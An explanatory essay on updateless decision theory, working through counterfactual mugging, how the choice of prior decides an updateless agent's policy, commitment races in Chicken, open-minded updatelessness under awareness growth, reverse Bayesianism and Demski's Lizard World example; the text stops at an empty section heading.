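# Which prior an updateless learned agent would commit from

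## What updateless choice is and why it needs a prior

In decision theory, an updateless agent works out which plan looked best from some earlier state of belief and carries it out, even where later knowledge makes a different act look better. Ordinary agents, which the literature calls updateful, take in what they have learned and do what looks best now. The two kinds of agent usually act the same way, but they differ when somebody rewards or punishes an agent for what it would have done in circumstances that never arose.

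Members of LessWrong, an internet forum, developed the idea from 2009 onward while asking how an artificial intelligence should make decisions. It doesn't specify which earlier state of belief the agent should go back to. This is least clear for a system that gets its behaviour from training, because nobody wrote a starting belief into it.

The vocabulary comes from Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how strongly to believe things and how to change one's mind. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it considers some piece of evidence, and a posterior is the set it assigns afterwards. The standard way to get from prior to posterior has two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. Suppose a woman has lost a key and thinks it is in her coat (50%), her desk (30%) or her car (20%). She searches the coat and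 finds nothing. She lowers the coat's probability to zero and scales up the other two by the same factor until they add up to 100%. The desk is now at 60% and the car at 40%, so the desk is still one and a half times as likely as the car.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so a ticket with a 30% chance of winning $10 has an expected value of $3. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet, such as "take the umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it", rather than a single act such as taking the umbrella.

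### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the standard test case. A perfectly honest being called Omega, which is extremely good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. (In Nesov's version, the reward is $10,000 and heads and tails are swapped.) The agent first hears of the game after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

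Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing, because Omega hands out money only on tails. Before the toss, or ex ante, being disposed to pay has an expected value of $450, since the agent has an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $1,000. An agent disposed to refuse gets nothing either way.

The even odds are doing a lot of work in that sum. Write p for the prior probability of heads:

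| Policy | After heads (probability p) | After tails (probability 1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | 1000(1 − p) − 100p |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy only if 1000(1 − p) exceeds 100p, which means p must be below 10/11, or about 0.91. The disposition to pay gains $10 on average at p = 0.9 and loses $45 at p = 0.95. For a cost c and a reward r, the threshold is r/(r + c), so it is about 0.99 with Nesov's $10,000 reward and one half when the stakes are equal.

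Someone who has seen the coin land heads has p = 1, and at p = 1 the formula gives −$100. The updateful and updateless agents can therefore use the same arithmetic and differ only in their value of p. This means the instruction "be updateless" doesn't determine the choice until somebody fixes p. An updateless agent pays if it evaluates its policies from p = 0.5 and refuses if it evaluates them from p = 0.95.

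This is easy to miss because whoever tells the story usually supplies the probability. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski (2024) points out that the agent in the story is told how the coin landed, and the person analysing the story then constructs a 50-50 prior for the agent. He thinks this step from a described problem to a sensible prior deserves study in its own right.

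A LessWrong member, MBlume, raised the same problem within months of Nesov's post. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) replaces the coin with an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble. Omega gives 1,000 units of utility for red and asks for 1,000 for blue, so a policy of paying is worthwhile only if the probability of red is above one half. But the agent has spent years investigating the marble, its estimate has gone up and down, and a prediction market has been tracking the same question. The agent could therefore use any of several probabilities. If its estimate of red was 40% one year and 60% the next, the choice of year decides whether it pays. One commenter thought it obvious that the agent should use its current probability, but by the time Omega asks for payment, the agent knows the marble is blue, and using its current belief is what an updateful agent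 does.

The prior has to cover more than the coin. In the comments under Nesov's post, someone imagined a second being, No-mega, which pays people who would have refused Omega. Another commenter worked out how this affects the decision when the reward is ten times the cost. If q is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, then with $100 and $1,000 at stake the disposition to pay is worth 450(1 − q) and the disposition to refuse is worth 1000q. Paying is better only if q is below 9/29, about 31%. One reader replied that No-mega hardly matters once Omega is standing in front of you, and was told, fairly, that this is updating. The better reply in the thread was that a being with the opposite habits is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. That may well be right, but it is also an assumption about the prior.

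### The rule and where it came from

Wei Dai set out the first general rule of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name "updateless decision theory", or UDT, came later. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits the invention to Dai and Nesov together. Dai was dissatisfied with the paradoxes in existing theories. The two main existing theories are causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. An agent following either one refuses Omega after heads, yet would see the value of agreeing beforehand, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out. An AI system whose earlier and later choices conflict in this way has a reason to rewrite itself, which is risky.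 Much of the interest in updateless rules comes from the hope that an updateless system would have no such reason. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when such agents keep their properties over time.

The tidiest statement of the rule is in Tyrrell McAllister's note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In the later of Dai's two versions, the agent computes for every policy f

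EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every complete history E that the world might have. M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how much the agent values it. In words: add up, over all outcomes, prior probability times utility, and choose the policy with the highest total. Only then does the agent look at its input and do what the chosen policy prescribes. (Dai's earlier version picks the best output for each input separately.) The function M does the job of the prior, and it belongs to the list of things that somebody must specify before the algorithm can run at all. When Dai works through counterfactual mugging, he simply writes a weight of 0.5 for each side of the coin into the agent's goal.

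An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Another of Dai's examples has an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it comes out, and better predictions score higher. The best policy is to name the share of red balls still in the urn, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball comes out. This looks like learning, but the agent chose a single policy at the start that gives different answers for different sequences of balls. It chose that policy because its goal gives equal weight to every order in which the balls might come out. If its prior had favoured orders with the red balls first, the best policy would have responded differently to the same balls, so the prior determines how the agent uses evidence.

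Demski returned to this in *Coherent Care* (2026), an essay broadly in favour of UDT. He observes that a causal or evidential decision theorist needs only the agent's present beliefs and available acts (plus, for the causal theorist, some information about causes). An updateless agent also needs a prior, which it has to supply itself because the decision problem does not contain one. He calls this "a real cost of UDT". The requirement is easy to meet for the idealised Bayesian agents of theory, whose designers give them a prior from the outset.

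### Resolute and sophisticated choosers

Philosophers had debated a closely related problem for some decades, under the name of dynamic choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later, rules out every plan she would then abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even if she would prefer a different act when the time comes.

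Suppose both of them hear about Omega's game before the toss. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would refuse to pay after heads, so she cannot adopt the disposition to pay, and she expects $0. She can do better only by binding herself in advance. Nesov suggests a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 to a third party if she fails to pay Omega. Odysseus did much the same when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. The resolute chooser expects $450 without a contract, because she decides before the toss to pay and follows through if the coin lands heads.

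Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to carry out a plan once doing so no longer benefits you. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses at length, illustrates the disagreement. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink, the next afternoon, a toxin that causes a day's illness. The money arrives before the afternoon, so by then you have no reason left to drink. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that drinking is rational for someone who did well to adopt the plan, because rationality consists in following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, rather than picking the best act each time. Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd. Michael Bratman's more cautious view gives weight to a plan partly according to whether one would regret abandoning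 it, which seems to offer little support for paying Omega $100 and getting nothing in return.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the sophisticated chooser's $0 counts against its decision rule. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. Someone who accepts this principle can keep refusing Omega and regret only that they could not bind themselves in advance. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, traces what the principle would imply for other debates in decision theory and recommends rejecting it.

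An updateless agent goes further than a resolute one. In Nesov's story the agent gets no warning, so it never made a plan that it could stick to. It pays anyway, because the plan it *would* have made includes paying. A resolute agent's plan comes with the beliefs she had when she made it, but a plan that nobody made has no date, so somebody has to choose the prior, the state of belief from which to judge it. That state of belief is the agent's time 0.

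### Why evidence does not repair the prior

Bayesians have long answered the complaint that priors are arbitrary by pointing out that, with enough evidence, it hardly matters where you start. Suppose two people are unsure whether a coin is fair or lands heads 80% of the time. One gives the biased coin a 50% chance, the other only 1%. After they see forty heads in fifty tosses, the first is more than 99.9% sure of the bias and the second about 99.4% sure. Their priors have "washed out", the phrase *Essays on Learning and Induction* uses for the general result, which requires that the two priors assign probability zero to the same events. Even for ordinary Bayesians, this result has limits. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that a finite amount of shared evidence need not bring two rational agents to agreement, and that they may move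 further apart even with endless evidence. Still, in a great many practical cases a poor prior does an updateful agent only temporary harm.

Suppose two agents assign different prior probabilities to Omega's coin landing heads, 0.5 and 0.95, and both then see that it landed heads. If they are updateful, they both conclude that the coin is heads and refuse to pay. If they are updateless, the agent with the 0.5 prior pays and the other refuses, and looking at the coin for longer won't bring them any closer to agreement.

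In an ordinary bet, what the agent does after heads affects only what happens after heads. That branch contributes p times its payoff to the agent's expected payoff, so as long as p is not zero, the best act within the branch is also the best act overall. The size of p doesn't affect the choice, and the updateless agent does what the updateful one would. In counterfactual mugging, handing over the $100 after heads also changes what happens after tails, so the choice depends on the ratio of p to 1 − p. The agent uses the ratio from time 0, when both branches were still open.

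In Demski's version of the story, Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 for each week it would have paid. The calculation in the hundredth week is the same as in the first, so an updateless agent that pays once keeps paying. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, giving up money for the sake of a world that never existed. This might not trouble an agent with excellent reasons for its even odds, but an agent whose odds were a poor guess at time 0 makes the same payments, and nothing it sees later will stop them.

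An updateless agent can still correct some mistakes. Suppose a laboratory tests the coin before the toss and reports that it is heavily weighted towards heads. The agent would have that report whichever way the coin fell, so it can adopt a policy of paying after heads unless the report shows a weighted coin. Any prior on which such reports are informative will favour that policy. But the agent cannot revise the weight it gave to a branch that it has since learned is not real, if its choice still affects the payoff there.

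This makes the old philosophical problem of the priors, the question of which priors are acceptable to begin with, more pressing. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior whose probabilities are coherent. For Omega's coin, that allows every p from 0 to 1, and so both paying and refusing. Objective Bayesians want the probabilities spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise, which gives one half for a coin but is much harder to apply where nobody has a list of the possibilities. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a third approach, which judges a prior by whether the posteriors it leads to converge on the truth. That is a reasonable test for an agent that will act on its posteriors. But the priors of 0.5 and 0.95 both pass it, since one look at the coin takes either of them to the truth, and they still lead an updateless agent to opposite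 choices.

### Chicken and commitment races

An unwelcome prior would matter less if only Omega, which is fictional, could exploit it, but the same structure arises wherever agents try to predict one another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each most wants to keep going while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing, so it pays to do it first. In a commitment race, each agent similarly gains by binding itself before it learns what the others will do, and the danger is that they all bind themselves and crash, as two drivers without steering wheels would.

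An updateless agent can commit to driving straight without throwing its steering wheel out of the window. If its prior makes the other driver likely to yield, the best policy judged from time 0 may be to drive straight regardless of what the other driver does. The agent will then follow that policy even when it can see that the other driver is not yielding. In *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever* (2023), Dai lists commitment races among the problems that his theory exposed and that nobody had definitively solved.

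Three questions remain. The first is which prior an updateless agent would commit from, particularly if it was produced by training and has no explicitly specified prior. The second is how the agent would treat its mathematical uncertainty. It can be as unsure of a sum it has not yet done as of a coin it has not yet seen, and could in principle refuse to update on either. The third is whether the lack of a settled prior makes a race to commit between advanced agents more or less likely.

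## A prior that leaves out a possibility: Chicken against an unyielding driver

In Chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window is relying on a belief that the other driver is the sort who gives way. If it has never occurred to her that some drivers don't, her prior leaves that case out, and she has committed herself without considering it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) builds a small model of this situation and asks what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of the missing possibility.

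They are concerned about early artificial general intelligence (AGI). Agents whom others know to be updateless have an advantage in a commitment race, so the race could push a system to commit before it has thought of everything relevant. For instance, it might not have thought of a bargaining partner's ideas about fairness.

### A driver who might not yield

In the model, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly. He moves first, either swerving or daring (driving straight on), and Alice sees his move before making her own. Her policy still affects his move, because he predicts how she would respond. He swerves if he predicts that she will dare whatever he does, and he dares if he predicts that she will swerve when he dares.

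Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. Against this driver, she should be someone who always dares.

Macé and colleagues then add a second type of driver, whom they call crazy, who dares no matter what Alice's policy is. He need not be mad. The label covers a driver who dares by mistake, or who wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. He may even be another Alice, who committed to daring from a prior of her own. If p is the prior probability that the driver is crazy, Alice's two serious options compare as follows:

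| Alice's policy | Normal driver (probability 1 − p) | Crazy driver (probability p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | He swerves: 0 | They crash: −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if he dares | He dares, she swerves: −1 | He dares, she swerves: −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better when p is above 1/10, because 10p then exceeds 1. At p = 0.05, always daring loses 0.5 on average and swerving loses 1, so an updateless Alice commits to daring. If the driver then dares, Alice can infer that he is crazy, because a normal driver would have foreseen her policy and swerved. She drives into him anyway, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega after heads. An updateful Alice would swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 10, and every normal driver would take advantage of that by daring.

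More generally, the threshold is what Alice loses by yielding divided by what she loses in a crash. If she lost 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, she should yield at any p above one in a thousand. The worse the possible conflict, the more her choice depends on the exact size of a very small probability, and people's estimates of such probabilities are seldom reliable.

### Committing before the possibility occurs to her

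Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy drivers. She is sure that a driver facing someone who always dares will swerve, so she expects her policy of always daring to get her 0. Then the driver dares. According to her picture of the game, this could not happen. Macé and colleagues assume that at this point the idea of a crazy driver comes to her. (They note that she might have thought of something else, for instance that he really did swerve and her senses deceived her.)

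Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't handle it, because updating only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) explains that, for a standard Bayesian, a hypothesis formulated later has a probability of zero and keeps it forever. Alice therefore needs some other rule for what to do about her commitment.

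If she is closed-mindedly updateless, she ignores the new idea and sticks to her plan. This keeps her consistent over time, but she crashes whenever the driver really is crazy. Her plan also doesn't always tell her what to do, since she might, for example, discover a rule that makes the planned act impossible. She could then take the closest act that is still possible, or be open-minded only in those cases.

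If she is open-mindedly updateless, she uses her current views to decide what prior she should have had at time 0 over the longer list of possibilities. She then follows the policy that was best under that prior among those consistent with what she has already done. Macé and colleagues call this ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness.

Open-minded Alice isn't updating when she adds the crazy driver to her list, because she doesn't treat the fact that the driver dared as evidence that he is crazy. If she decides that she should have given crazy drivers a 5% chance at time 0, she dares and crashes, as she would have if she had known about crazy drivers all along and given them that chance. If she decides on 50%, always daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

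### How a normal driver exploits an open mind

In this version of the game, what Alice does can depend on what she has seen and also on what she is aware of. That gives three possible histories, and her policy needs a move for each:

- In h1 she has seen the driver swerve and knows only of normal drivers.
- In h2 she has seen him dare and knows only of normal drivers.
- In h3 she has seen him dare and knows of both types.

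Alice never acts in h2, because a dare always makes her think of the crazy type and takes her to h3. The history h2 is there because it belongs to her original view of the game, in which she planned for a dare without knowing what it would make her think of. She plans to dare in h1 and h2, but what she does in h3 is still open.

A normal driver who meets a closed-minded Alice foresees that she will dare in all three histories, so he swerves. She ends up in h1 with a payoff of 0 and never finds out that crazy drivers are possible.

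Now he meets an open-minded Alice whose revised prior would put p above 1/10. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of crazy drivers, conclude that she should have planned to swerve, and swerve. So he dares, although he is normal and would have swerved if she had been certain to dare. His dare works only because it makes her think of crazy drivers. Alice gets −1, whereas the closed-minded Alice got 0.

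Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if some adversary benefits from making the agent aware of something new, and the policies the agent then thinks best earn less against that adversary than the ones it thought best before. Open-minded Alice meets both conditions whenever her revised p is above 1/10.

She could protect herself by being open-minded with an exception: she revises her plan when her awareness grows, unless revising it would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps to the old plan. This is what the authors call unexploitable open-minded updatelessness. The payoffs for the different Alices are:

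| Alice | Against a normal driver | Against a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded (ex-ante optimal), revised p above 1/10 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded (ex-ante optimal), revised p below 1/10 | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded (unexploitable) | 0 | −10 |

### Why the authors accept exploitation

When the revised p is above 1/10, Alice can't have both properties, because her revised prior makes swerving in h3 the only best policy, while daring in h3 is the only policy that a normal driver can't exploit. The same conflict can arise in other games, but only if an adversary can show the agent something that changes its mind about the best policy in the adversary's favour. The change must also hurt the agent where it faces the adversary, yet still be worth making across all the possible worlds together.

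Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because they think the unexploitable one gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. An Alice who follows the unexploitable version will sooner or later face a driver who has dared, and she will dare too, even though she believes crazy drivers were common enough to make swerving the better plan.

Another point in favour of their choice is that open-minded Alice does no worse than if she had known about crazy drivers from the start and given them a probability of one half. In that case, she would have planned to swerve, normal drivers would have foreseen this and dared, and she would have got −1. Normal drivers can exploit her because her value of p is high, and they could do so even if she had always been aware of crazy drivers.

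That defence depends on the value of p she arrives at. Suppose Alice meets a long series of drivers, one in a hundred of whom is crazy. A closed-minded Alice loses 0.1 per meeting on average. An open-minded Alice who settles on p = 1/2 loses 1 every time, because all the normal drivers dare too. If three drivers in ten are crazy, the closed-minded Alice loses 3 per meeting on average and the open-minded one still loses 1. Open-mindedness helps if the revised prior is on the correct side of the threshold, but if it isn't, Alice can lose ten times as much as she would have by staying closed-minded.

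A rival who understands this has a reason to act strangely, so that Alice starts to consider possibilities that benefit the rival. This looks a lot like the original commitment race, except that agents now race to shape one another's awareness. Open-minded Alice has some protection, because a dare can add the crazy driver to her list but is not supposed to make him more probable. If her principles imply that such drivers were always rare, she keeps daring, whereas an updateful Alice swerves at every dare. A normal driver who foresees that open-minded Alice will keep daring won't dare her.

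The protection depends on Alice keeping the new idea separate from the event that prompted it, which may be hard. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models agents for whom becoming aware of something is informative, including a case where it changes one player's view of whether the other is rational. Alice would never have thought of crazy drivers if nobody had dared, so she may be tempted to treat having thought of them as evidence that they are common. But a normal driver who expects her to reason this way will dare too, and then she can't infer from the dare which type she is facing.

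An open-minded agent also might not stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want to become closed-minded only for at least one of three reasons: rethinking takes too much computation, it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or others would treat it differently if it were closed-minded. The third reason is a real concern in a commitment race, because a rival may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, and the policy may therefore work better as a threat.

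### What the revised prior should be

The model takes as an input a theory of which prior is right for each state of awareness, so it doesn't determine what p should be. The paper acknowledges this and discusses several candidates without settling on one.

The simplest prior is the objective Bayesians' even spread, given by the principle of indifference. With two types of driver, p = 1/2, so Alice swerves. The paper uses this as an illustration and calls it unrealistic. One problem is that p depends on how finely Alice divides the drivers into types. If she distinguishes ten kinds of normal driver and one kind of crazy driver, indifference gives p = 1/11 and she dares, even though the drivers are the same.

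*How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives an example of someone who reasons this way and seems quite sensible. You wonder whether your friend Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and with no evidence favoring any of these, you give each a probability of a third. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You now see four positions, still have no evidence favoring any of them, and give each a quarter. Your probability that Jan is a liberal has risen from a third to a half, though you have learned nothing about Jan.

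Another candidate prior gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. "Always dare" is a much shorter rule than "predict Alice's policy and respond as well as possible", so a simplicity prior might make crazy drivers quite likely. But "always swerve" is just as short, and the length of any rule depends on the language it is written in. Macé and colleagues add that such methods will often take too much computation to carry out.

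They find it slightly more realistic for Alice to ask what would have produced drivers of each type. Evolution, for example, might have made some creatures prefer to crash into opponents who won't yield. This at least connects p to facts about the world, but Alice then needs prior probabilities for the different evolutionary histories, and the same question comes up about those.

### Reverse Bayesianism

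The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known rule for awareness growth in 2013, under the name reverse Bayesianism. It says that a new possibility should take its probability from the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between the old ones stay as they were:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P is the agent's probability function before the growth, P⁺ is the one after it, and A and B are possibilities she already knew about. If it strikes the woman who lost her key that she may have left it at work, the desk and the car both lose probability to make room, but the desk should remain one and a half times as likely as the car. The appeal of the rule is that ordinary updating preserves ratios too.

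The rule doesn't determine Alice's p. She began with one type of driver at probability 1, so she has no ratio to preserve. Suppose she had distinguished timid normal drivers (60%) from bold ones (40%). If she now gives crazy drivers 20%, the others go to 48% and 32%. If she gives them 5%, the others go to 57% and 38%. Both revisions keep the ratio at three to two, but she swerves under the first and dares under the second. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) makes the general point that the rule leaves the revised probabilities partly open, and proposes an extra assumption to narrow them down.

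Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that reverse Bayesianism fails even as a partial guide, using two examples that have the same form but need opposite treatment.

Suppose you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and give Bob and the landlord a 50% chance each. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give "a tenant is singing" 50%. Then you realize there may be another tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism, you must keep the probabilities of "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" in their original one-to-one ratio. You must therefore give zero probability to another tenant singing, even though you are now aware of the possibility.

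*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) states the rule only for incompatible propositions. This excludes the direct comparison of "Bob" with "a tenant", but the problem remains because "landlord" is incompatible with both and has to keep a one-to-one ratio with each.

An obvious repair, which Steele and Stefánsson have considered, is to require constant ratios only where the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison. This works well in the flat example. The landlord and Bob stay equally probable, and the probability of "a tenant" goes up. You could assign a third each to the landlord, Bob and the other tenant.

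Mahtani then gives a coin example with the same structure. You think heads and tails are equally likely, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads corresponds to the landlord, the lion to Bob, and Stonehenge to the other tenant. Under the repaired rule, heads and the lion must stay equally likely, so giving Stonehenge any probability means lowering heads below one half, which is absurd for a fair coin. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction will give the correct answer in both cases, because the two cases are formally identical.

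Steele and Stefánsson raise a different objection to the rule, using cases in which a new idea changes how likely old ones seem relative to each other. You see your partner going into your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your birthday party. You hadn't thought of that, and now an affair seems less likely compared with their simply being friends. The ratio between those two probabilities has changed, and nobody would call you irrational. Special relativity similarly changed physicists' relative confidence in different claims about the speed of light.

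The party example is quite close to Alice's situation, since in both a new idea supplies a new explanation for somebody's odd behaviour. A defender of the rule could say that awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and that a separate piece of learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens that could count as the separate piece of learning. They think that awareness growth replaces the old set of possibilities with a new one, in which even familiar propositions are related differently. If so, there is no general way to say which beliefs the new idea has left untouched, so "change as little as possible" is no longer a usable instruction.

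Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by splitting awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises her view of what is possible, then extends her probabilities to cover it. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can properly state a rule like reverse Bayesianism. Economists have loosened the rule instead. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent used to think possible. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) lets an agent who is very slightly unsure of her prior drop it for another when her awareness grows.

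In a game, somebody may have chosen what to make you aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out that using a mechanical rule to extend one's beliefs to whatever an opponent reveals may not fit the opponent's incentives. It proposes applying the rule only to types that the newly informed player can't rule out. This wouldn't help Alice, because a dare doesn't let her rule out either type of driver if both would dare at her.

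### Leaving room for what one has not thought of

Alice might have avoided the problem by admitting at time 0 that her list was probably incomplete and setting aside some probability for "a driver of some kind I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. Suppose she had given the catch-all 30% and guessed that half of these unknown drivers would dare whatever she did. The probability of facing such a driver would then be 15%, which is above the threshold. If the remaining drivers behaved normally, she would have planned to swerve even though she had never thought of a crazy driver.

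The usual complaint is that nobody has a basis for choosing the 30%. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models agents who suspect that their beliefs are incomplete, notes that such an agent can't just move a little probability onto the missing models, because she doesn't know which ones they are. But de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that we often know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you have reason to think that it is neither a novel nor a book of poems, even if you can't say what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that nobody has yet written down the true one.

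This seems right, and it helps Alice. If opponents have often surprised her before, she has grounds for giving the catch-all a sizeable probability. She still has to guess that half of the unknown drivers would dare regardless, and her track record is less useful for that guess because a rival who has studied her can choose how to surprise her.

The term "open-minded" comes from work on the catch-all by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, who proposed a Bayesianism in which new hypotheses take their prior probability from the catch-all as people think of them. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed that this proposal loses one of the main attractions of Bayesian learning. A standard Bayesian who has the true hypothesis on her list will almost surely converge on it, but an open-minded one may not, because an endless stream of false hypotheses, each made to fit the data so far, can keep misleading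 her. In their repaired version, a new hypothesis gets no credit for fitting data that came in before anyone proposed it. Open-minded Alice follows a similar rule when she refuses to count the dare as evidence for a crazy driver, even though such a driver would explain it.

Mahtani suggests a different source for the missing number. She thinks we usually have some attitude to a possibility before it consciously occurs to us, and that the attitude shows in our dispositions. If Bob lives in what looks like shared student housing and you have never visited before, another tenant would hardly surprise you, but if you have stayed there many times, you would be astonished to find one. Neither visitor had thought of another tenant, yet they already differed in some way. If Alice is like this, her p may already have been settled at time 0 by how she would have bet on crazy drivers if someone had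 mentioned them. Mahtani doesn't extend the account to radically new concepts, which may matter most to a system bargaining with minds very unlike its own.

Pettigrew's view of what we do when our awareness grows is close to the open-minded approach. Sometimes a new possibility makes you see that you would have started from different probabilities had you known of it at the start. Your old prior then no longer binds you, and you may go back, choose a new prior over the longer list of possibilities, and update it on all your evidence. Open-minded Alice also goes back and chooses a new prior, but she doesn't update it on her evidence.

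Pettigrew is much less sure that anything dictates the new starting point. He applied six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating to awareness growth. The arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support three different rules for new awareness: one that permits any revision, one with modest constraints, and one he considers implausibly strict. He also argues that these arguments bind only someone whose old prior still has authority for her. On this view, one Alice could rationally decide that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of 5%, and another that she should have given them 20%. The first doesn't give way when the driver dares, so she crashes into him if he is crazy, while the second gives way even if he is bluffing.

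## A prior that includes too much: the Lizard World

Alice got into trouble because her prior left something out. The obvious precaution is a prior that leaves out as little as possible, and an agent that has to learn needs one anyway. A Bayesian learner is guaranteed to do well only in worlds that match something in its prior, as the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The usual example of a broad prior is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every world a computer program could generate and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It therefore gives a little probability to many very odd worlds.

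An updateful agent can put up with them, because most of the odd worlds predict things that don't happen and soon lose their probability. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that an updateless agent may never be free of them. (This is the essay with Omega's weekly visits, which also goes by the title *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*.)

### Refusing Omega to please the lizards

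Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and a 50% chance to living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They pay a large reward to anyone whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do, and the policy includes what the agent would have done on Earth. (They overlook one lapse: changing your policy to win their reward is not itself updateful.)

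The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega's coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for $100. Being disposed to pay is worth $450 on Earth, as before. If the lizards' reward is worth L, the two policies compare like this:

| Policy on Earth | Earth (probability 1/2) | Lizard World (probability 1/2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $450 | $0 | $225 |
| Refuse Omega | $0 | L | L/2 |

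If L is more than $450, the agent refuses, even if it has lived on Earth for decades without seeing a talking lizard and is as sure as anyone can be that it will never meet one. It refuses because its conduct on Earth affects what it would have received in Lizard World, and it still weighs that effect by the 50% probability it started with.

The example uses 50% to be vivid, but the problem remains at lower probabilities. If the prior probability of Lizard World is w, the agent refuses whenever L exceeds 450(1 − w)/w. That threshold is $44,550 when w is one in a hundred and about $450 million when w is one in a million. A broad prior contains worlds with rewards of every size, so a low probability protects the agent only if there is a limit on how much it can value an outcome.

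Demski thinks the usual, unqualified claim that UDT pays Omega assumes that the agent has already learned a fair amount about the world, that it has good evidence that it faces the problem as described, and that nothing else in its prior affects what it should do there. The last assumption is hard to believe for an agent with a broad prior.

One commenter replied that a broad prior would also contain anti-lizards, who punish whatever the lizards reward, so the two should roughly cancel out, as with No-mega. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case. He doubts that everything cancels, but now claims only that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably give more weight, in many situations, to imaginary alternatives than to what it knows about its own world.

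The weaker claim seems right on arithmetic alone. Suppose the prior gives 1% to lizards and 0.9% to anti-lizards, who pay the same reward to agents who would pay Omega. Refusing to pay Omega is then better once the reward exceeds about $441,000. The anti-lizards raise this threshold roughly tenfold, but they would have to cancel the lizards exactly to remove the problem.

### Is this every Bayesian's problem?

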